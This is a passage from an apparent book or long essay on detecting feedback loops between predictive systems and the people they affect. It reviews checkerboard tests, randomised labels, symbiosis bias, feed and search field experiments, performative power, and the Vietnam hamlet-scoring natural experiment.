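Noise injection compares two successive predictions about the same case, but a lender or a fraud team may never see the same case twice. In these settings, the loop can change which cases arrive. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for such streams of new cases, called checkerboard detection.

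Suppose a lender divides its applicants into lower and higher earners. For the first thousand applications, it approves all the lower earners and refuses all the higher earners. It then reverses the rule after every thousand applications. A plot of the decisions by income and time looks like a checkerboard. If approvals attract similar applicants, the share of lower earners among applicants will rise while the lender approves them and fall while it refuses them.

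The alternation separates this effect from outside trends. Suppose approval raises lower earners' share of applications by 6 points over a period and refusal lowers it by 6, while a factory closure adds 2 points every period. Their share then rises by 8 points in approval periods and falls by 4 in refusal periods. The difference is 12 points, the same as without the closure, because the closure's effect doesn't reverse every thousand applications.

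The published test does this with the labels in a classification task. It compares the first 100 and last 100 cases in each period, measuring how the density of correctly predicted cases changed for each class, and does the same for wrongly predicted cases. A Mann–Whitney test then ranks all the changes together and checks whether those for one group tend to rank higher.

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran the test on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. It detected strong loops almost every time but often missed weak ones. Longer periods improved detection because the loop had more time to build up. In simulations without a loop, the test produced false detections in 0 to 20 percent of runs, depending on the experiment, although its significance level was 1 percent. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe this rate as low, but it could be a serious problem for an institution, since checking 20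 systems without loops might produce as many as four false alarms.

The choice of test may explain part of the excess. If the correct and incorrect shares come from the same window, they add up to one, so when one rises, the other falls by the same amount. The Mann–Whitney test assumes that the two groups of changes are independent. When they mirror each other like this, a test set to a 1 percent false-alarm rate gives false alarms about 7 percent of the time. An operator could avoid the problem by randomizing the order of the reversals and comparing the result with what other random orders would have given.

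A more basic limitation is that the test needs a population that is still changing. In one experiment, an ordinary classifier handled some of the cases alongside the checkerboard:

| Share of cases that the ordinary classifier handled | Runs in which the test found the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 4% |

The classifier always made the same prediction in the same region, so it soon pushed the stream into a stable state. The mix of cases then hardly changed, which left little for the checkerboard to measure. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest giving the checkerboard all the cases at the start and phasing the classifier in. Adding noise to predictions still works after a loop has settled, as long as people keep responding to the predictions, so it is the better choice for a system that has been running for years.

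The researchers added loops to three real datasets because they knew of no real dataset with a confirmed one. The test detected the loops almost perfectly in two of them, on drinking water and loan applications, except when the loop was very weak. In the third, on credit-card transactions with a fraud rate of 0.17 percent, it detected nothing at any loop strength. Sudden outside changes did little harm to detection unless they came more often than the reversals, whereas ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish outside changes from a loop. The checkerboard can still mistakenly detect a loop if a group of cases happens to drift from one region to the other within a period, because that looks like a response to the predictions.

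It is also the most disruptive of these methods, because the lender in the example would refuse people it expected to repay and lend to people it expected to default, a thousand applications at a time.

### Random predictions before deployment

The simplest experiment takes place before a model has been trained. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning predictions at random while an organisation is still collecting its training data. A lender could randomly label half of its applicants "high risk" and half "low risk", treat them according to their labels, and count the defaults in each group.

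If the lender's analysts chose the labels, the high-risk group would probably default more often even if the labels had no effect. When a coin toss assigns the labels, a large enough difference in defaults must come from the labels and the lender's response to them.

If *a* and *b* are the outcome rates in the two groups, the paper's formula for the number of people needed in each is

*N* = 3.841 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

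where 3.841 is the value that a chi-squared statistic must exceed for significance at the 5 percent level. Suppose 10 percent of people default with a low-risk label and 12 percent with a high-risk label. The sum of the rates is 0.22, so the top of the fraction is 0.44 − 0.0484 = 0.3916. The bottom is 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008. This gives 3.841 × 489.5, or about 1,880 people in each group. If the label raised defaults from 10 to 30 percent, about 31 people in each group would be enough.

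Gower-Winter and Krempl present the formula as the minimum for reliable detection, but their derivation doesn't support that. They fill in a table with the average number of defaults each group would have, then solve for the *N* at which the table's statistic is exactly 3.841. Real samples vary around the average, and about half will give a statistic below 3.841, so a lender who follows the formula will miss a real effect about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detection, a common standard in medical trials, requires about twice as many people.

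| Outcome rates in the two groups | Per group, even odds | Per group, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1.2% | 20,900 | 42,700 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,200 | 14,800 |
| 10% and 12% | 1,880 | 3,840 |
| 10% and 30% | 31 | 63 |
| 60% and 80% | 41 | 83 |

The last row is the school example, where help raises the graduation rate from 60 to 80 percent. A single large school could detect an effect that large, but not an effect of one percentage point.

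Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of rates that can't be distinguished with a given sample *regions of indistinguishability*. If the starting rate is 10 percent, a lender with 100 people in each group has even odds of detecting a rise to about 20 percent. With 1,000 in each group, it has the same odds of detecting a rise to 12.8 percent, and with 10,000, a rise to just under 11 percent. Smaller rises fall inside the region, so a result of "no significant difference" is very little evidence about whether one occurred.

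### A test on clothes shoppers

Gower-Winter and Krempl tested the method on real data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some of its recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They kept only the left and right positions, treating position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position made a significant difference to clicks in the men's section (*p* = 0.014) but not in the women's section (*p* = 0.87).

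The effect in the men's section was tiny. The researchers detected it in 9 percent of random samples of 10,000 and 52 percent of samples of 100,000. Clicks were rare, which made the effect harder to detect. When the researchers discarded most of the views without a click, they detected it in 23 percent of samples of 1,000, up from 5 percent. This doesn't reduce the number of people whose pages are randomised, because the shop must show the items and wait for clicks before it knows which views to discard.

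This result doesn't establish that men and women respond differently, because it rests on one significant and one insignificant *p*-value rather than a test of the difference between them. Also, an item's position on a page isn't really a prediction. The data show that position affected clicks, but not that the clicks changed what the site recommended next.

Random assignment used alone always leaves this gap, because it tests only whether predictions change outcomes, and a loop also requires outcomes to change later predictions. Suppose a label raises defaults from 10 to 12 percent, and a model that predicts a probability between 0 and 1 later learns from those defaults. If people respond in proportion to the prediction, moving it from 0 to 1 adds 0.02 to the outcome, so the gain is about 0.02. A large bank could detect this effect, but the loop would never run away. A rule with a cut-off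 could produce a much sharper response, so judging the loop requires knowing both the size of the effect and how the institution acts on its scores.

### Late outcomes and effects that cancel

Outcomes such as graduation, default and relapse can take years. Gower-Winter and Krempl note that a tester can either wait for every outcome or analyse the ones that have arrived. The organisation may change its policy during the wait. Analysing early can give the wrong answer if the label affects when an outcome happens. If a high interest rate causes a borrower to default in month three instead of month thirty, a comparison after six months will count an extra default, even though the borrower would have defaulted anyway. Errors in recording outcomes can also create a false difference or hide a real one.

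Effects that differ between people are harder to detect. Suppose a warning that a pupil may fail encourages half of a school's pupils, raising their graduation rate by 10 percentage points, and discourages the other half, lowering theirs by 10. The overall rates are equal, so the test finds nothing, although the prediction affects every pupil. For this reason, Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can show that predictions influence outcomes but can't rule it out. A school could compare the rates within each type of pupil, but it would have to guess the right types beforehand and have a full sample for each comparison.

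### When one case affects another

All of these calculations assume that treating one person does not affect the others. This assumption fails whenever both groups in an experiment supply data to the same model, and the resulting error can hide a loop completely.

An analyst who compares treated and untreated cases can miss a loop if both groups share one model. Suppose a system retrains every month with a gain of 0.5, and an experimenter raises its output by one unit for half of its cases. If each half had its own records and its own model, the treated half would end up 2 units higher (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) and the other half wouldn't change. If both halves share one model, the push raises the average output by only half a unit, and the model's response raises the output for every case. That response settles at 0.5, so treated cases end up 1.5 units higher and untreated cases 0.5 higher.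 The difference between them is 1 unit, the same as the experimenter's push, which is what the analyst would see if there were no loop.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this kind of error *symbiosis bias* and report signs of it in a large commercial recommender. The company had boosted recently published items in some countries but not others. Consumption of new items also rose in countries without the boost whose users had similar tastes to users in the boosted countries, presumably because the shared model had learned which new items people liked. Brennan and colleagues say this correlation across countries falls short of rigorous proof. The Los Angeles policing trial was also open to symbiosis bias because it used shared crime records.

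Experimenters can give each group its own records and its own model, but each model then learns from less data and performs worse. The smaller group's model worsens more, which introduces a new bias. They can also assign whole clusters of similar users to the same group, though clusters are never perfectly separate. Or they can split the items as well as the users, but then everyone has a smaller catalogue. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) consider complete isolation often infeasible.

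Sharing only the records that both models would have produced may be a compromise between full sharing and full separation. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in online advertising, where a model chooses an advertisement and bids for the space to show it. In the simulation, one model was trained on its own records plus the 22 percent of the other model's records where both would have picked the same advertisement. It came closer to an undisturbed model than models trained with full sharing or full separation did. In a live test with one advertiser, the undisturbed model paid 19.58 per click in local currency, the fully shared version 9.73, the fully separate version 10.74, and two filtered versions 20.02 and 24.94. These live figures only weakly support the simulation, because the final comparison lasted three days and the 95 percent interval for the undisturbed model alone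 ran from 13 to 32.

A fixed budget of visits creates a spillover in the other direction. If random noise raises one building's score enough to get it one of the inspection office's 100 visits, another building loses a visit. Comparing the two buildings exaggerates the effect because it counts the same visit twice, once as a gain and once as a loss. Assigning whole districts or whole months to different rules would reduce this problem but leave far fewer units to compare.

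### The ethics of random treatment

Adding noise to the order of search results is easy to justify. Deciding at random who gets a loan, a hospital bed or a visit from an inspector is harder to justify. No hospital could randomise the choice between curative and palliative care, which is Gower-Winter and Krempl's leading example, because a patient who would have survived with treatment might die as a result.

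One way to reduce the harm is to randomise only the doubtful cases. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) analyses a rule in which people with the highest scores always get the treatment, people with the lowest never do, and chance decides for those in between. A scholarship programme in Nebraska worked this way. The paper compares this rule with a strict cut-off, where analysts can learn about the effect only by comparing people on either side of the cut-off. Its main model assumes that half of the people get the treatment, that scores are evenly spread, and that outcomes change linearly with score in both the treated and untreated groups. The model's formulas give the following trade-off.

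| Share of people randomised | Information, relative to a strict cut-off | Benefit of targeting that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| Middle 20% | 1.24 | 96% |
| Middle 50% | 2.31 | 75% |
| Everyone | 4 | None |

"Benefit of targeting" here means the extra good done by treating the people with the highest scores instead of choosing at random. Randomising the middle fifth loses only 4 percent of that benefit, because the people who swap places have nearly the same scores. The gain in information is also modest, because conclusions about people far from the cut-off still depend on the straight-line assumption. An institution could therefore miss a loop that acts mainly on people with extreme scores.

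Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that chance can be fairer than a strict ranking. They build on the philosopher John Broome's account of *claims*, which are reasons why a person is owed a good as a matter of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery respects both claims. Broome adds that if one patient's claim is only slightly weaker, it would be strange for that patient to have no chance. This leads to a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. With one place and three candidates with claims of strength 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the chances would be 45, 40 and 15 percent.

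Jain and colleagues also argue that because scores are uncertain, a strict ranking repeats its mistakes on the same people. If ten employers use the same hiring software with the same cut-off, an applicant just below it is refused ten times. If each employer gave that applicant an independent 10 percent chance of acceptance, the risk of ten refusals would fall to 35 percent. Early refusals can also weaken a person's record and so lead to later ones, and Jain and colleagues want to use lotteries to interrupt this pattern. On this view, randomness helps to weaken a loop as well as to detect it. In the inspection example, splitting half of the visits evenly reduced the gain from 1 to 0.5.

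I find this argument persuasive for scarce goods that many people deserve, such as scholarships, interviews or places on a support programme. It doesn't extend to punishments and accusations. Nobody has a claim to be investigated for fraud, so a lottery that sends investigators to innocent people can't be justified as giving them a fair chance. An agency could more easily defend randomly sparing some of the people its system flags, although it would have to accept that a few real cases will go unexamined. The argument also doesn't apply where nothing is scarce. If a hospital can treat everyone who would benefit, fairness gives it no reason to withhold treatment at random.

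Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate if an organisation can't afford or justify the experiments needed to detect a subtle effect, unless a method without intervention can detect it. They warn that such methods usually need more data. Their suggestion reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a system runs until someone demonstrates harm.

A general rule against deploying any model whose effect can't be detected would be too strict, because an effect can go undetected either when it is small or when the test has too few people. If a bank randomises 20,000 applicants in each group and finds nothing, any average effect is probably small. A clinic that randomises 50 patients in each group has only an even chance of detecting that a label raised deaths from 10 to 25 percent. The clinic therefore has a much stronger reason than the bank not to deploy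 its model. In both cases, the figure to ask for before deployment is the largest effect that the test could have missed.

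## Field experiments on social media feeds and search

Adding randomness to a system's output usually requires control of the system, which outside researchers don't have. But they can pay people to change a setting, or ask them to install a browser extension that alters what a platform displays. Experiments of both kinds have tested how much feeds and search engines change what people do. A few have also examined how what people do affects what the platform shows them later.

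### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The default algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice of feeds to run an experiment that didn't need the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each one a feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

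Because participants had already chosen a feed before they joined, the study contains two experiments. It tested switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
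| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Every difference between the first two columns is statistically significant, and no difference between the last two is. On an index combining all the policy and current-events questions, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching off moved people by 0.02 standard deviations. A shortage of participants can't explain the missing effect, because that half of the study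 was three times as large. Party identification and hostility towards the other party didn't change in either half.

Gauthier and colleagues describe the last row of the table as the proportion of people who followed any conservative account, and give an interval of 0.5 to 7.0 points for the increase. But only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed supplied these data, and a yes-or-no outcome in a group that small would give an interval of roughly −1 to 9. The narrower interval better fits the average share of each person's followed accounts that were conservative, and one of the paper's charts uses the label "conservative share". On either reading, people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up following more conservative accounts.

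### What outlasts the algorithm

The algorithmic feed contained more posts from political activists than the chronological one (27 percent against 22) and fewer from news organisations (11 percent against 27). Gauthier and colleagues propose that some users followed the activists they discovered there and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. An account stays on a user's follow list until the user removes it, whichever feed they use.

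To isolate this effect, the researchers compared the contents of people's chronological feeds at the end of the study. No algorithm ranks that feed, so a difference between randomly assigned groups must come mainly from the accounts they follow. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher for those assigned to the algorithm. The groups had not differed this way before the experiment, and switching the algorithm off produced no such difference.

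Suppose a user follows eight activists, then finds and follows four more through the algorithm. A switch-on test compares this user, who now follows 12, with someone who never had the algorithm and still follows eight. A switch-off test compares two people who have both used the algorithm for years, one of whom has just stopped. Both follow 12, so the test shows no difference.

A switch-off test can therefore miss a loop whose effects are stored in its inputs. The same thing would happen if the invented inspection office cancelled its scheduling program and had a manager divide the visits using the same records. East would still get 60 of the 100 visits, and an auditor might conclude that the program had never affected the schedule. To avoid this mistake, a tester can start with people the system hasn't reached yet, clear the stored inputs when switching off the algorithm, or keep the test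 running until those inputs are out of date.

The algorithm's effects may persist in people's opinions as well as in their follow lists, since a person whose view of Zelensky has changed may keep the new view. The survey took place while the people who had switched to the algorithmic feed were still using it, so it can't show whether their opinions moved because of the accounts they followed or because of the other posts the algorithm added.

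Self-selection also weakens the comparison between the two halves of the study. Participants were randomly assigned a feed for the experiment, but they had chosen their starting feeds themselves. Those who began on the chronological feed were more likely to have a college degree (63 percent versus 56 percent) and to use X for serious news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still make people both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly to an algorithmic one. A cleaner test would put chronological users on the algorithmic feed for some weeks and then switch a random half of them back.

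Even that test would leave out part of the loop. The study shows that the algorithm changed whom people followed and that the new follows changed their chronological feeds, but it doesn't measure how those follows changed the algorithm's later ranking. If following four activists leads the algorithm to suggest many more, the gain is high, and if it leads to hardly any, the process stops after one round. The table suggests the second possibility, because after seven weeks the people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along. The evidence is weak, though, because the two groups had chosen different feeds to begin with.

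### Why Facebook and Instagram showed no effect

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known earlier experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

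The 2020 experiment differs from the switch-on half of the X study in platform, period, outcomes and direction of the switch. Platform and period may well matter, since X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023 and people go to X for politics more than to most other sites. But the switch-off half of the X study also found no effect, on the same platform, in the same weeks and with the same questions as the switch-on half. Only the direction of the switch, or the kind of person who starts on each feed, can explain the difference between the two halves. The 2020 experiment tested only switching off, so its result is what one would expect from the X study.

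The choice of outcome explains less. A study that measured only party identification and hostility would have missed the effect of switching on, since neither changed. But hostility did change in a later experiment on X, in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the feed, and this affected how users felt about the other party. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert suggests that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The expert adds that the experiment ran during the most heated phase of the 2024 election, so the effect may not be the same size in calmer times.

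Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some further support for the storage explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Deactivation removes the stored input as well as the algorithm, because people no longer see posts from the accounts they follow. It also removes everything else about Facebook, so the comparison is suggestive at best. To find out whether Facebook's algorithm has a lasting effect, researchers would have to switch it on for people who had never used it.

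### YouTube, from recommendation to viewing and back

*Counterfactual bots* can separate a recommender's influence from a viewer's own choices. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used more than 150 Google accounts. Each bot first watched videos from a real person's history, then followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule instead of making that person's later choices. The main finding, according to co-author Manoel Ribeiro, quoted in Brown (2024), *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, is that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they typically do.

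This is good evidence that viewers' own choices matter more than current recommendations in leading them to radical videos, but weaker evidence about the loop. The researchers could wipe a bot's account, but the history they then gave it came from a person who had been using YouTube with its recommender on. If earlier recommendations had shaped that person's tastes, the bot's history already reflected that influence.

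Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) skewed recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, and found limited effects on political opinion (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The result is evidence against quick persuasion, but it can't rule out a process that takes weeks, as the one on X may have.

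The study that comes closest to measuring a whole loop changed YouTube's input instead of its output. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) asked frequent users to install a browser extension for four weeks. After a week of observation, the extension began playing a news video in a background tab every ten minutes, so YouTube recorded an interest in news that the user hadn't expressed. After two weeks it stopped playing the videos and recorded what happened in the final week. The analysis covers 1,188 people, 430 of whom received this treatment.

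| Treated group | Week before | During treatment | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| News among recommended videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News among videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the control group, the news share of both recommendations and viewing fell slightly during the treatment weeks. The news share of the treated group's recommendations stayed high after the extension stopped, presumably because the news videos were still in their watch histories. As on X, ending the intervention did not remove its effect on the inputs. The fall in viewing is harder to explain if recommendations were driving what people watched. Yu and colleagues point out that the final week coincided with Christmas or New Year for most participants.

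They also estimated each link from daily data. When the news share of recommendations rose by one percentage point, the news share of viewing rose by 0.16 points the next day. When viewing rose by one point, recommendations rose by 0.02. Yu and colleagues call this a reinforcing loop in which recommendations have the greater influence. Multiplying the links gives its gain:

0.16 × 0.02 = 0.0032

At that gain, the loop would add only about a third of one percent to any initial change. But a next-day estimate misses effects that build up over time, and a watch history lasts much longer than a day. The team's preliminary tests with *sock puppets*, automated accounts that replayed real watch histories, allow a rough longer-run estimate. Adding news videos equal to 10 percent of an account's history multiplied the news share of its recommendations by 1.86. If these accounts started near the 8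 percent that human participants saw, the news share of recommendations rose by about 7 points when the news share of the history rose by about 9, or roughly 0.75 points per point.

The best estimate of the other link comes from the week after the treatment, when recommendations were 11 points above their starting level and viewing was 7 points higher than in the control group. If the recommendations caused all of the extra viewing, the strength of that link is about 0.6 and the gain is about 0.5, enough to double an initial change. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the loop exists, but the loop's strength could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

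The loop changed what people watched, but over two weeks the extra news had no detectable effect on their political participation, polarisation or the accuracy of their beliefs.

### Performative power

These experiments measure different behaviour on different platforms, which makes their results hard to compare. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a common measure of how far a platform can move the people who use it. The investigator chooses a population, a kind of behaviour to record, and a set of actions *f* that the firm could take, such as changes to its ranking rule. If *z* is a person's current behaviour and *z*(*f*) is what it would be after action *f*, then

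performative power = the largest average distance between *z* and *z*(*f*), over all the actions *f*

For watch time, the distance could be the number of minutes by which viewing changes. If a firm's most effective action would change viewing by an average of six minutes a day, its performative power is six minutes a day.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm fitting its model to existing data has a loss at most 4*LP* above the lowest it could achieve, where *P* is its performative power and *L* limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. A firm with little performative power therefore gains little by steering people rather than just learning from existing data. In the paper's market model, competition reduces this power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can each end up with none. The ability to personalise decisions increases a firm's power.

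The definition takes the largest effect over all available actions, so an experiment with any one action gives a lower bound, which can be far too low. If we knew only that switching off X's algorithm left political views unchanged, the lower bound would be about zero, which is consistent with any amount of power. The definition also starts from people's *current* behaviour. A platform's past influence that persists in people's follow lists counts only if some available action would change that behaviour again.

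Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam to derive a lower bound on how much a firm can change clicks by reordering advertisements. The study compared cases in which two advertisements had almost equal ranking scores, so a tiny difference decided which went first. Moving from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, an increase of about 21 percent over the second position's average of 0.0233. The firm could change clicks by at least this much by swapping the two positions for everyone, provided that one user's advertisements don't affect what another user clicks.

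### Swapping search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the same kind of effect on ordinary search results, without help from the search engines. Their browser extension hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds while it rearranged the page according to a random draw. Over five months, 85 volunteers made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

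The first result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension swapped it with the second, a drop of 44 percent. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 percentage points, well over half of its clicks. On pages that also had shopping boxes, the combination of advertisements, boxes and a one-place demotion reduced its clicks by 66 percent, though such pages made up 3.2 percent of the data. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The European Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a two-place drop.

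The Commission's figures came from its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how an investigator could use click effects to measure one company's power over another. Suppose a price-comparison site gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google, and 70 percent of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two places. If small changes to the page can cut clicks in those places by about 53 percent, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the site's traffic. As Hardt and colleagues also stress, measuring this power doesn't establish that a firm has used it or that anyone has been harmed.

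Whichever item the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the tested rankings are close to performatively stable, so a search engine that ranked results only by clicks could keep whichever of these rankings it started with.

Google's usual first result, however, received more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when the extension moved one of them there. This suggests that Google's order does reflect relevance. An ordinary click log would not have contained this evidence, which comes from the swaps.

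## The Vietnam bombing score as a natural experiment

Late in the Vietnam War, a rounding rule in an American computer program gave nearly identical places different security grades, and those with the worse grade came under fire more often. The difference in grades was close to random, so Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, could use it as a natural experiment where deliberately randomizing the bombing would have been unethical. They measured both halves of a feedback loop in which worse grades led to more bombing, which changed conditions on the ground and lowered later grades.

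### How a hamlet got its grade

The United States and South Vietnam were fighting the Viet Cong, communist insurgents who were hard to tell apart from other villagers. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary until 1968, wanted to manage the war with numbers, and in 1967 the two allies set up the Hamlet Evaluation System. At first, American advisers graded each hamlet (a cluster of houses within a village) from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 showed that the grades didn't always match conditions in the hamlets, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective measure.

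In the revised system, advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. A computer sorted most of the answers into 19 submodels. For each submodel, it started with equal probabilities for five security classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), then updated them with Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies each class's probability by the chance that a hamlet in that class would produce the reported answer, then rescales the results to add up to one.

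Suppose an adviser reports that nobody saw armed insurgents this month, and that this answer would come from 95 percent of A hamlets, 80 percent of Bs, 50 percent of Cs, 20 percent of Ds and 5 percent of Es. (These numbers are invented.) After this answer, the hamlet has a 38 percent chance of being an A, 32 percent of being a B, and 20, 8 and 2 percent for the rest. An A counts for 5 points, a B for 4, and so on down to 1 for an E, so the hamlet's expected score is 3.96. More answers of the same kind raise it:

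| Reassuring answers | Expected score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.96 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.31 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.48 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.58 | 5 |

The computer rounded the score for each submodel to a whole number, then merged the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade was left. When it merged two, it averaged them and rounded down.

In a simplified system with only two submodels, suppose two hamlets both score 4.7 on the first, which rounds to 5. On the second, one hamlet scores 4.4999, which rounds to 4, and the other scores 4.5001, which rounds to 5. The first hamlet's average is then 4.5, which is rounded down to a B, while the second hamlet's average is 5, which is an A. The planners who allocated air strikes would see the hamlets a whole grade apart, although their underlying scores differ by only 0.0002.

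Planners couldn't correct for this because the computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores, as Dell and Querubin explain in a summary for the economics site VoxEU. Advisers couldn't aim for a particular side of a threshold because the probability tables were secret. The tables were also fairly arbitrary. For one submodel, the designers asked field officers to estimate the probabilities, received widely scattered replies, dropped the most extreme and averaged the rest. A slightly different group of officers would have produced slightly different thresholds.

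Dell and Querubin rebuilt the unrounded scores from the original answers and probability tables. They then calculated how far each hamlet's scores were from the nearest threshold at which its overall grade would have changed, and compared hamlets just below the thresholds with hamlets just above. They included each hamlet only the first time it came near a threshold, because later bombing could have affected whether it came near one again.

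### From the grade to the bombs and back

The next table gives the difference in the share of months in which air or artillery fire hit in or near a populated area. A positive number means more fire on hamlets just below a threshold.

| Period | Difference (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter before the score | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Quarter the score described | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Next quarter | 5.4 | 1.4 |
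| Average of all later quarters until US withdrawal | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Next quarter, using 1969 scores | −1.6 | 1.9 |
| Average of all later quarters, using 1969 scores | −0.2 | 1.7 |

The rise was 5.4 points, against an average of 28 percent of months. Before the score existed, hamlets on either side of a threshold came under fire about equally often and were similar in most other measured respects.

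The 1969 data serve as a placebo test. The system was still a pilot that year, so the computer calculated scores but nobody circulated them. If hamlets just below the thresholds had some hidden feature that led to more bombing, they should have been bombed more in 1969 as well. They weren't, so the circulated grade very likely caused the later difference.

The grade doesn't seem to have directly changed much besides the bombing. Dell and Querubin found no jump at the thresholds in the next quarter's American or South Vietnamese ground operations, naval attacks, local defence forces or development teams. They can therefore attribute later changes mainly to the strikes.

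Bombing made hamlets less secure within a quarter. Dell and Querubin combined all the security questions into an estimate of the probability that a hamlet belonged to the more secure of two classes. This probability averaged 65 percent, and going from no strikes to the average level lowered it by 19 percentage points. Advisers' answers to the same kinds of question went into the next score, so a hamlet that had fallen below a threshold only because of rounding was now more likely to deserve its low grade.

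This explains why the difference in bombing lasted, averaging 4.4 points until the Americans left. Without a loop, a hamlet at 4.4999 and one at 4.5001 would have almost the same chance of scoring above 4.5 next time, so the difference should have vanished once the next score came out.

These two figures allow a rough estimate of the gain. If the difference started at 5.4 points, averaged 4.4 over eight quarters and shrank by the same proportion each time, each quarter's difference was about 94 percent of the one before. The standard errors are large, so the gain could be anywhere from about two-thirds to more than 1. Some of the persistence may also come from anger that outlasted a single quarter rather than from new bombing. Still, the estimate suggests a strong loop, whereas Jabri's policing figures implied a gain well below 1.

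The loop was strong between hamlets, but it did not make total bombing keep growing. Corps commanders planned most strikes in advance within a fixed quota, and the share of months with strikes in the sample was lower after scoring (26 percent) than before it (36 percent). Under a quota, a loop can shift strikes between hamlets without increasing the total, just as it can shift the inspection office's 100 visits between places. Some of the 5.4 points may therefore be strikes that would otherwise have hit hamlets just above a threshold.

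### What the bombing did to the hamlets

Dell and Querubin report the effects of going from no bombing to the average level over the rest of the war. The 95 percent intervals below follow from their estimates and standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 | 4 to 26 |
| Active guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 | 5 to 49 |
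| Active Viet Cong political branch | 25% | +25 | 6 to 45 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | −1 to 18 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |

The directions are consistent, but the sizes are very uncertain and depend on a large extrapolation. At the thresholds, the grade changed bombing by only 4.4 points. The table scales the results up to a change of 26 points, which assumes that the effects grow in proportion to the bombing. Dell and Querubin could observe a difference in guerrilla squads of only about 4.5 points, which becomes 27 after scaling. If the first bombs on a hamlet did most of the damage, or if people reacted only after many raids, the scaled figures are wrong.

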